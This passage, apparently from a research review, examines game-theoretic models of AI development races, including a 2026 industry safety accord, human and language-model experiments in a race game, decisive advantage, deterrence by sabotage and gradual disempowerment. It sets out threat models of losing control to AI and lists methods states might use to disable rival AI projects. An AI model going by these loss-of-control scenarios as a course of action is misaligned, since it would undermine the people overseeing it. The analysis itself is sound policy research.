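Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger in markets below this cutoff and increase it in larger ones. A government that subsidised careful work in a crowded market could therefore increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

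Gan's most surprising result is that average spending on capability research falls to 0.06 percent when every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All developers then work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. A developer that speeds up its research also brings forward everyone's finish and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs the whole extra danger against the benefit of finishing earlier, which is the same trade-off that a common rule is based on.

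Bostrom's warning that openness could make the race closer concerns a more limited openness than this, so the two arguments only seem to conflict. If findings spread eventually but a developer can use its latest ones first, rivals stay close and a small head start is still worth having. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, and he accepts that delays or private research would bring back part of the race.

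Each developer would also have an incentive to withhold its best finding. Complete openness would therefore need enforcement, as a speed limit would, and hidden results may be harder to detect than a large data centre. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the model also omits the danger that criminals or terrorists would use the findings.

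### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Weeks earlier, Amodei, one of the signatories, had called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

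The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. A company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

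None of these commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

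Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, which follows directly from how he set up the model. Developers in it already know the danger, and an agreement that does not limit their research shares changes neither the prize nor the harm they ignore. Real audits could show a company that its systems are more dangerous than it thought, an effect the model excludes.

The accord could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every developer devoted 10 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 percent. If each devoted 25 percent, it would fall to 54 percent. Developers would offset part of the benefit by racing faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. If they devoted the same 25 percent to safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

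Developers respond similarly to better safety research. If safety research produced knowledge 25 percent faster and developers kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But they would instead spend 61 percent of their computing power on capability research, which would raise the chance to 66 percent.

A fall from 75 to 54 percent is worthwhile, and slightly larger than one developer could achieve by almost stopping. When Gan holds a single developer to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what applying the rule to everyone achieves. The single developer's restraint is unconditional, because developers in this model can't watch one another and respond. But the accord sets no minimum for safety spending, so it doesn't require the fivefold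 increase on which the 54 percent depends.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law containing the same four layers would require the audits, but each company would still choose its own speed.

A common limit on speed would also have to be allowed under competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. He argues that the law could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

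## Do people and AI systems race as the models predict?

The models described so far predict what developers would do if they calculated correctly. Two experiments from 2026 put people and language models into a small AI race and recorded their choices. Both build on an older model in which developers calculate very little and mostly copy whoever is doing well.

### Developers that copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money. Unsafe work is faster but risks a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which the developer worked unsafely. Developers earn some income every round, and the first to complete all the steps wins a large prize.

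Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Successful strategies therefore spread, much as they do under natural selection.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, winnings can be compared as the number of prizes won in the time a safe developer takes to finish one race. Before any setbacks, two safe developers racing each other average 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones average 0.75. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one gets 1.5 and the safe one gets nothing. If half the population is unsafe, a safe developer averages 0.25 and an unsafe one averages 1.125 times its chance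 of avoiding a setback. Unsafe work therefore tends to take over unless the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, although developers would all be better off working safely once the risk is above 33 percent. With five developers in each race, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The 33 percent figure depends on counting an early finish as valuable in itself. If only the size of the prize mattered, developers would be better off if they all acted safely, however small the risk.

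Long races can instead make developers more cautious than is best for their own earnings. Income during the race matters most, and developers that copy their rival's last move do well because an unsafe rival can exploit them only once. If each round brings in 4, safety costs 1 and nobody inspects the developers, this conditional caution tends to spread once the risk is above 25 percent, even though developers would earn more by all being unsafe until the risk reached 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but their measure of welfare is the developers' own earnings, which leaves out anyone else a disaster would hurt.

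They also tried letting a disaster take the safe rival's earnings. In short races this changed almost nothing, because a developer that has lost the prize has little other income for a disaster to take. In the 2013 model's terms, e is already close to 1. In long races it made unsafe work more common, because being careful no longer protected a developer's income.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies how many rivals each developer has. On a grid where everyone has four rivals, the results barely change. In networks where a few hubs have far more rivals than most developers, unsafe work becomes much rarer in short races, and the hubs tend to work safely. In long races, making the largest hub always work safely is usually enough to make all 1,000 developers do so. But the benefit nearly vanishes when each developer's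 earnings are divided by its number of rivals. The benefit depends on a hub collecting separate winnings from every rival, which it could not do in a race for one decisive prize.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

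Each participant ran a company racing against another participant's. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. In each round, the companies earned 1 unit each if both moved safely and 2 units each if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, it earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

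Only a company that won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. A loser kept its earnings however many unsafe moves it had made. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's moves that were unsafe multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner that had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

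For players who make the same move throughout, average earnings are as follows.

| Risk cap | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 10 percent cap, players hardly face a dilemma, because each does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At the higher caps, the game looks like a trust dilemma.

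Safety is harder to sustain, however, because players can change their minds. A single unsafe move wins the race by half a step against a rival that is always safe. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent cap, that move carries a 10 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. The 2013 model creates the same temptation, since the slightest lead wins for certain.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent cap and 56 percent at both the 60 and 90 percent caps. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later. The higher rate of unsafe moves there is clear in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of players at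 the 10 percent cap, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent cap.

If players strongly imitate success, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest cap, 98 percent at the middle cap and 2 percent at the highest. People responded to the risk far less than the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer match by assuming that players imitate success only weakly and often try strategies at random. This closer match shows that the model is compatible with the data, but it is weak evidence that the model explains them.

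### Reacting to the rival

Participants' choices depended more on what their rival had just done. If a player had been safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had been unsafe as when the rival had been safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to 65 percent. A second analysis, which allows each pair its own underlying tendency, finds a ratio of only 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of that drop could arise because the players' influence on each other helps shape their pair's tendency.

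The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This increase is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

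Being unsafe is also an unusually easy choice for a trailing company in this game, because it earns more that way in every round and faces no risk if it stays behind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a trailing state that gambles may cause a catastrophe that it would suffer too. Some of what looks like fear of losing in the game could simply be players choosing the move that earns more.

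Before the race, participants also chose among six gambles of increasing risk. Their choice did not predict how often they were unsafe.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models each play the game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose them 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Five of the seven models come from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, although the paper's title calls them frontier models.

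Their responses to risk differed just as much.

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People (after the first round)** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

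Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe play almost every time at the 10 percent cap and almost never at the 90 percent cap. Its behavior was closer than any other player's to the sharp switch in the evolutionary model.

People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared in the human games, but only two appeared in Claude Opus 5's, both beginning with a safe move from each side. Some of this difference is expected because the human sample contains hundreds of individuals, while each set of model games repeats one system.

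Playing against a copy could also make a model look more cooperative than it would be in a real race. Two copies with the same habits can both stay safe without either having to rely on an unfamiliar opponent. Companies using different models would not have that advantage, and these games don't show how a cautious model would play against a reckless one.

The researchers tested only the two small OpenAI models in races of three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate shows the steady rise with more players that the theory of crowded races might suggest. This is a poor test of that theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

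Position in the race affected how often GPT-5-nano played unsafely but hardly affected the other model. With no further instructions, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe moves 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. This may be only because frequent unsafe moves put a player in the lead. Across the models tested, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than most changes in the game's risk did.

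It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules were identical. It never made unsafe choices when the story was about technology, but made them up to a third of the time in other stories. The seven models may well understand the game better than Qwen did, but their moves alone can't show whether they do.

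### A loss that only the winner bears

The human results give some support to an assumption behind pacing agreements, that competitors respond to each other's conduct. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because they expect others to respond, and many participants did seem to respond to both safe and unsafe moves. But participants saw every rival move immediately after making their own, and AI companies can't monitor each other nearly as well.

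Neither experiment can show that competition made anyone reckless, because unsafe moves earned more in every round and there was no comparison group that played without a rival or a prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing models focus largely on winner-take-all contests and arms races, and that joint safety testing or shared profits could make AI development less like either. Varying the prize would test this more directly than varying the risk.

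The game also omits much of what theorists dispute. All players start level and can gain a lead only through unsafe moves, so there is no capability gap like the one in the 2013 model. Players can see each other's positions and even the smallest lead always wins, so the results can't show whether secrecy or luck makes a race safer.

It is also unclear whether people playing for £2 behave like heads of companies or governments. Role-playing exercises offer more realistic situations but have a similar problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which participants act as leaders in an AI race. Most players were American or European and were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but it was unclear whether being comfortable made their portrayals accurate. Even Americans had trouble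 switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

Other experiments do give players a shared loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats one in which six people each start with €40 and must together contribute €120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, they risk losing whatever they kept. Even when that risk was 90 percent, only about half the groups reached the target. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) uses a similar game, but chance determines which round is the last, as in the AI race experiments. These games show that a large shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, but they have no prize for being first.

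Combining the prize with a shared loss could reverse a player's best response. Suppose that, under the rules of the 2026 experiments, the risk cap is 90 percent and the rival is unsafe in every round. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind. This player loses the prize but faces no risk, and keeps about 17 units on average. A player who is unsafe from the start ties and keeps about 7. If a single draw could instead wipe out both players' earnings, finishing just behind would be worth less than 2 units and tying would still be worth 7, so the player would do better to be unsafe from the start.

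## Does the danger depend on one developer pulling decisively ahead?

In the 2013 model and in both experiments, whoever finishes first automatically gets the prize. A real developer that built superintelligence first would still have to turn its lead into power over rivals with armies, nuclear weapons and AI that might be almost as good. If it couldn't, the prize would be smaller than expected, and perhaps too small to justify a reckless race.

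In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat the possibility of a decisive advantage as part of what makes AI development a race. A race needs a finish, and they note that "there is no GDP race" because economic growth doesn't have one. Gaining a decisive advantage would be the finish. If the winner had no such advantage, the other countries could resist it together and perhaps catch up in time, so losing would be much less frightening.

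### The case that a lead becomes decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would then be missing five years' worth of progress at the old pace.

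Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dominance that such a lead might bring. With the lesser kind, a state could subdue its rivals with cyberweapons or advanced drones, but nuclear deterrence would survive. The greater kind, which they call a "strategic monopoly", would end nuclear deterrence as well. AI might track submarines, find every mobile missile launcher, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Between nuclear powers, only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage. They add that even if the feedback loop levelled off early, the first state to start it might stay ahead for years.

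### Why it might not

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first to a particular level would then matter little unless the runner-up was far behind. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. If military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, fairly slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could build them.

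Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI won't make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Even if an AI had a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and each search were independent, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of finding all ten.

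Fearon's argument is persuasive about weapons people can already imagine, but weaker about inventions nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues repeat a comparison between people trying to foresee such inventions and gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The prize could also still be large, since Fearon accepts that a state might gain huge economic and conventional military advantages and still be unable to invade a nuclear rival safely.

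A leader may also lose its lead to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a determined operation by a powerful state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and moving up would take far longer than a few months. A rival that stole a finished model would catch up at once if it had the skill to use and improve it.

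Rivals can also copy a better model without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American federal agencies have accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this, although analysts said it was not the only reason for China's progress.

Copying the leader's model would close less of the gap in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a model stolen three months ago would lack what now takes two and a half years of progress. The thief would need to keep stealing, or have enough chips to continue from the stolen model at the same speed.

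### How far apart are developers now?

Several organisations measure the gaps in months. The research group Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones on an index that combines many tests, and separately estimates the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks.

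| Comparison | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the American frontier, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| The same model, judged by DeepSeek's own figures | 2 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Recent open-weight models behind closed ones on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 | Clark |

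The third row shows how much the results depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's figures come from benchmarks it selected, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public.

Even an eight-month gap is substantial on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. A lead of this size matters a great deal to customers, but it falls far short of the ability to disarm a nuclear power.

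The gap can also change quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had "reset the AI race overnight". But a joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, a skill closer to what a decisive advantage would require. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was warning that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as the United States restricted chip exports and companies cracked down on distillation.

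The leading American companies are closer to one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 topped Epoch AI's index in August 2025 with a score of 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 154, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 the same month, three and a half months after GPT-5's release. At the end of 2025, the margins of error for the three companies' best models overlapped.

All these figures describe released models, so they miss models that companies use only internally. They also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both developers advance at the same steady speed. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a follower that started seven months late would be only a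 quarter of the way up the capability scale when the leader finished.

A decisive lead therefore looks more plausible between the United States and China than between two American companies, though either would depend on very rapid progress in the final stage. But a small gap can also be dangerous. In the 2013 model, a close rival makes the leader cut its precautions, provided that both think the prize is worth having.

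### Could rivals stop a leader by force?

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that a state close to superintelligence would invite attack. They expect rivals to disable the state's AI project whether or not the state could control the AI, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The methods they list start with espionage, followed by secret tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and missile strikes on data centres. A state could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

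A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. In the even, winner-take-all race between two states that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state whose rival pauses wins safely 69.5 percent of the time if it races and 50 percent if it pauses too. If the rival could disable a racing project more than 28 percent of the time and then win safely itself, the state would do better to pause, even if it considered catastrophe no worse than defeat.

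This works only if the rival leaves careful projects alone. If it attacks every advanced project, it reduces careful and hasty developers' chances by the same proportion, and haste remains as attractive as before. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, with inspections where possible. But they also argue that a careful superpower that kept control of its superintelligence would still threaten its rivals' survival, so rivals would have reason to attack it too. The threat of attack would then discourage states from building superintelligence at all. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, though not one that lasts for decades.

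*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. Rendall and colleagues are doubtful because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

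In a fast takeoff, a rival would have little time to notice the intelligence explosion, agree on what it meant and act. Sabotage is therefore a less dependable check when a lead is most likely to become decisive. It also doesn't restrain a race between companies in the same country, because they can't lawfully attack each other's data centres.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Developers act on the prize they expect, so doubts that anyone can gain a decisive advantage make the race safer only if developers share them. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues similarly that a state may attack if it fears its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike, even if that capability is a fantasy. Frelinger and Mueller's later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), attributes an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming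 and enduring first-mover advantage".

The formula for e shows how much a mistaken expectation can raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the winner's real advantage, W, is only 0.1, and a catastrophe would be as far below total defeat as total defeat is below victory, so C is 1. Then e is 0.05. With two developers, public capabilities and μ = 1, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. Now suppose the technology is the same, but both developers think there is a 30 percent chance that the winner will take everything. Their expected advantage is 0.37, so e rises to 0.185 and the chance of catastrophe to 17 percent. If they are certain that the winner will take everything, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent.

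Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make second place easier to survive. They would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. If this lowered the expected W from 1 to 0.5 on both sides, the chance of catastrophe in the example would fall from 42 to 23 percent. A defence on only one side would reduce the risk less, because the other side would still expect to lose everything.

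States can also be wrong about whether they have a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the belief that others are racing as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Danger alone doesn't remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. To reflect the risks of a race, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

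Their case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival. With the lower payoff, holding back is better if it makes the rival over 33 percentage points more likely to hold back too. That could happen if the rival is racing mainly out of fear, but not if it has already decided what to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race.

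They also leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If two states expected racing each other to leave them below zero on this scale, each would do better to hold back even if the other raced.

### When careful developers can still fail

The 2013 model assumes that any developer can make its AI completely safe. This assumption is easy to relax, but with it the model can't show how much of the real danger comes from competition.

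Suppose that even a developer taking every precaution has only some maximum chance of success, and that weaker precautions reduce that chance in proportion. This multiplies every payoff by the same number, so the developers take the same precautions as before. The results for two developers with e = 1, μ = 1 and public capabilities are as follows.

| Best possible chance of safe AI | Catastrophe if they race | Catastrophe if both are fully careful | Share of the danger that care removes |
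|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 97% | 90% | 7% |

The harder it is to build the system safely, the more an agreement has to prohibit. If nobody knows how to do it, an agreement to build carefully achieves almost nothing, but an agreement not to build could still achieve a great deal. In the last row, two fully careful developers average only 0.05 each, so both would prefer to leave superintelligence unbuilt if they valued the present situation at more than a twentieth of the value of a safe victory.

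If making AI safe requires little sacrifice, developers don't need an agreement, because nobody gains much by neglecting safety. Competition does the most damage when developers can make AI safe only by giving up speed they need to win.

In the 2013 model, developers can also add safety at any moment, but some safety methods may take time to learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argue that a developer has to be able to stop when its AI is about to become more capable than the developer knows how to handle safely. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if the developer can't act on the results.

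Developers who agree to stop racing late can't immediately make up for lost time. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each year of racing took a year of pausing to undo. By the time the developers stopped, their failure to coordinate had also become a technical problem.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the most advanced AI, both to study and to use as a research assistant, so slowing down would delay that research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but answer that a developer moving twice as fast spends half as long with each generation of systems, and so learns less before the next one arrives. If the supporters are right, the best plan might be to reach a useful level of AI quickly and then wait there while it helps with the research, but a race makes waiting difficult.

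Some of the necessary work can't go much faster, no matter how much AI is used. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and rival governments need time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

### Catastrophe without a finish line

Other writers describe disasters that involve no winner. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines people training AI to improve things they can measure, such as reported crime, while slowly losing control of what they care about. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes companies that automate until they mostly trade with one another and use up resources that people need to live. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if AI systems do what individuals want, because competition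 keeps pushing people to rely more on AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of process alongside the race and expect it in armies as well as companies. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like shutting down the power grid.

| | Race for one prize | Gradual competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Who causes the harm** | The developer that finishes first | Many companies and governments, through small steps |
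| **Finish line** | The first superintelligence | None |
| **Correcting errors** | Possible only before the finish | Possible early on, then increasingly costly |
| **What an agreement must cover** | How a few developers build AI | How much whole societies rely on it |

Responsibility is much clearer in a race. If the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, a more careful winner might have prevented it. In Critch's story, by contrast, replacing one reckless company with a careful one changes little, because another company takes over the role the careful one refuses.

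A gradual process gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but each chance is easier to pass up because no single step looks decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back control. A race offers fewer chances, though the final approach to superintelligence might alarm people more than another year of automation would.

An agreement to prevent a race could focus on the few developers with the largest data centres. Limiting their speed would give everyone else time to adapt, but it would not stop companies and armies from handing more decisions to the AI they already have. An agreement about how people use AI is also much harder to check. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets. They propose that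 leading states and companies form a "cartel" with common standards that make military AI recognisable. This might help limit what armies delegate to AI, but it would not stop a company from replacing its managers with AI.

The gradual accounts differ in how much they depend on technical difficulty. Christiano's story depends on people not knowing how to train AI to do what they really want, so better training methods could prevent much of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to a pure failure of coordination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that reliable alignment would by itself remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and the gradual transfer of power to AI.

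In the 2013 model, a safe victory ends the danger for good. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a later, stronger system could go wrong even after the first one proved safe. A world that survived the race could still lose control gradually, especially if the winner's lead was not decisive and competition continued.

### What is left if the prize is modest

Someone can expect failed coordination to cause catastrophe without assuming anything about how fast takeoff is or how many actors are left at the end. They need only believe that developers gain from steps that endanger others, bear only part of the harm and can't hold one another to restraint, and that restraint would reduce the danger.

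The models already cover much of this range, from the 2013 model, which has a single prize, to *Racing to Ruin*, which has no finish line. A person can therefore blame failed coordination while expecting a fast takeoff rather than a slow loss of control among many actors, or while thinking that nobody will ever dominate the world.

A modest prize weakens the argument that began with the 2013 model. If W is 0.1 and C is 9, then e is 0.01, and well-informed developers in the example with two developers and public capabilities run only a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe could also be severe even if the prize is modest. Fear of retaliation might stop a victorious state from attacking a nuclear power, but it might not stop an AI with goals of its own. Developers who understood this would have little reason to rush, since they would be risking a great deal for a small gain.

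Most of the danger would then have to come from other sources. Developers might overestimate the prize, or they might keep racing without one because each small advance earns them enough. Both possibilities are serious, but ordinary remedies could address them, such as better information, liability and rules that a government can revise after a mistake. The claim that a few months' lead decides the outcome, with no second attempt, depends on the leader gaining a decisive advantage.

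The remaining 1 percent risk is low by the standards of these models, but it is more than 3,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.
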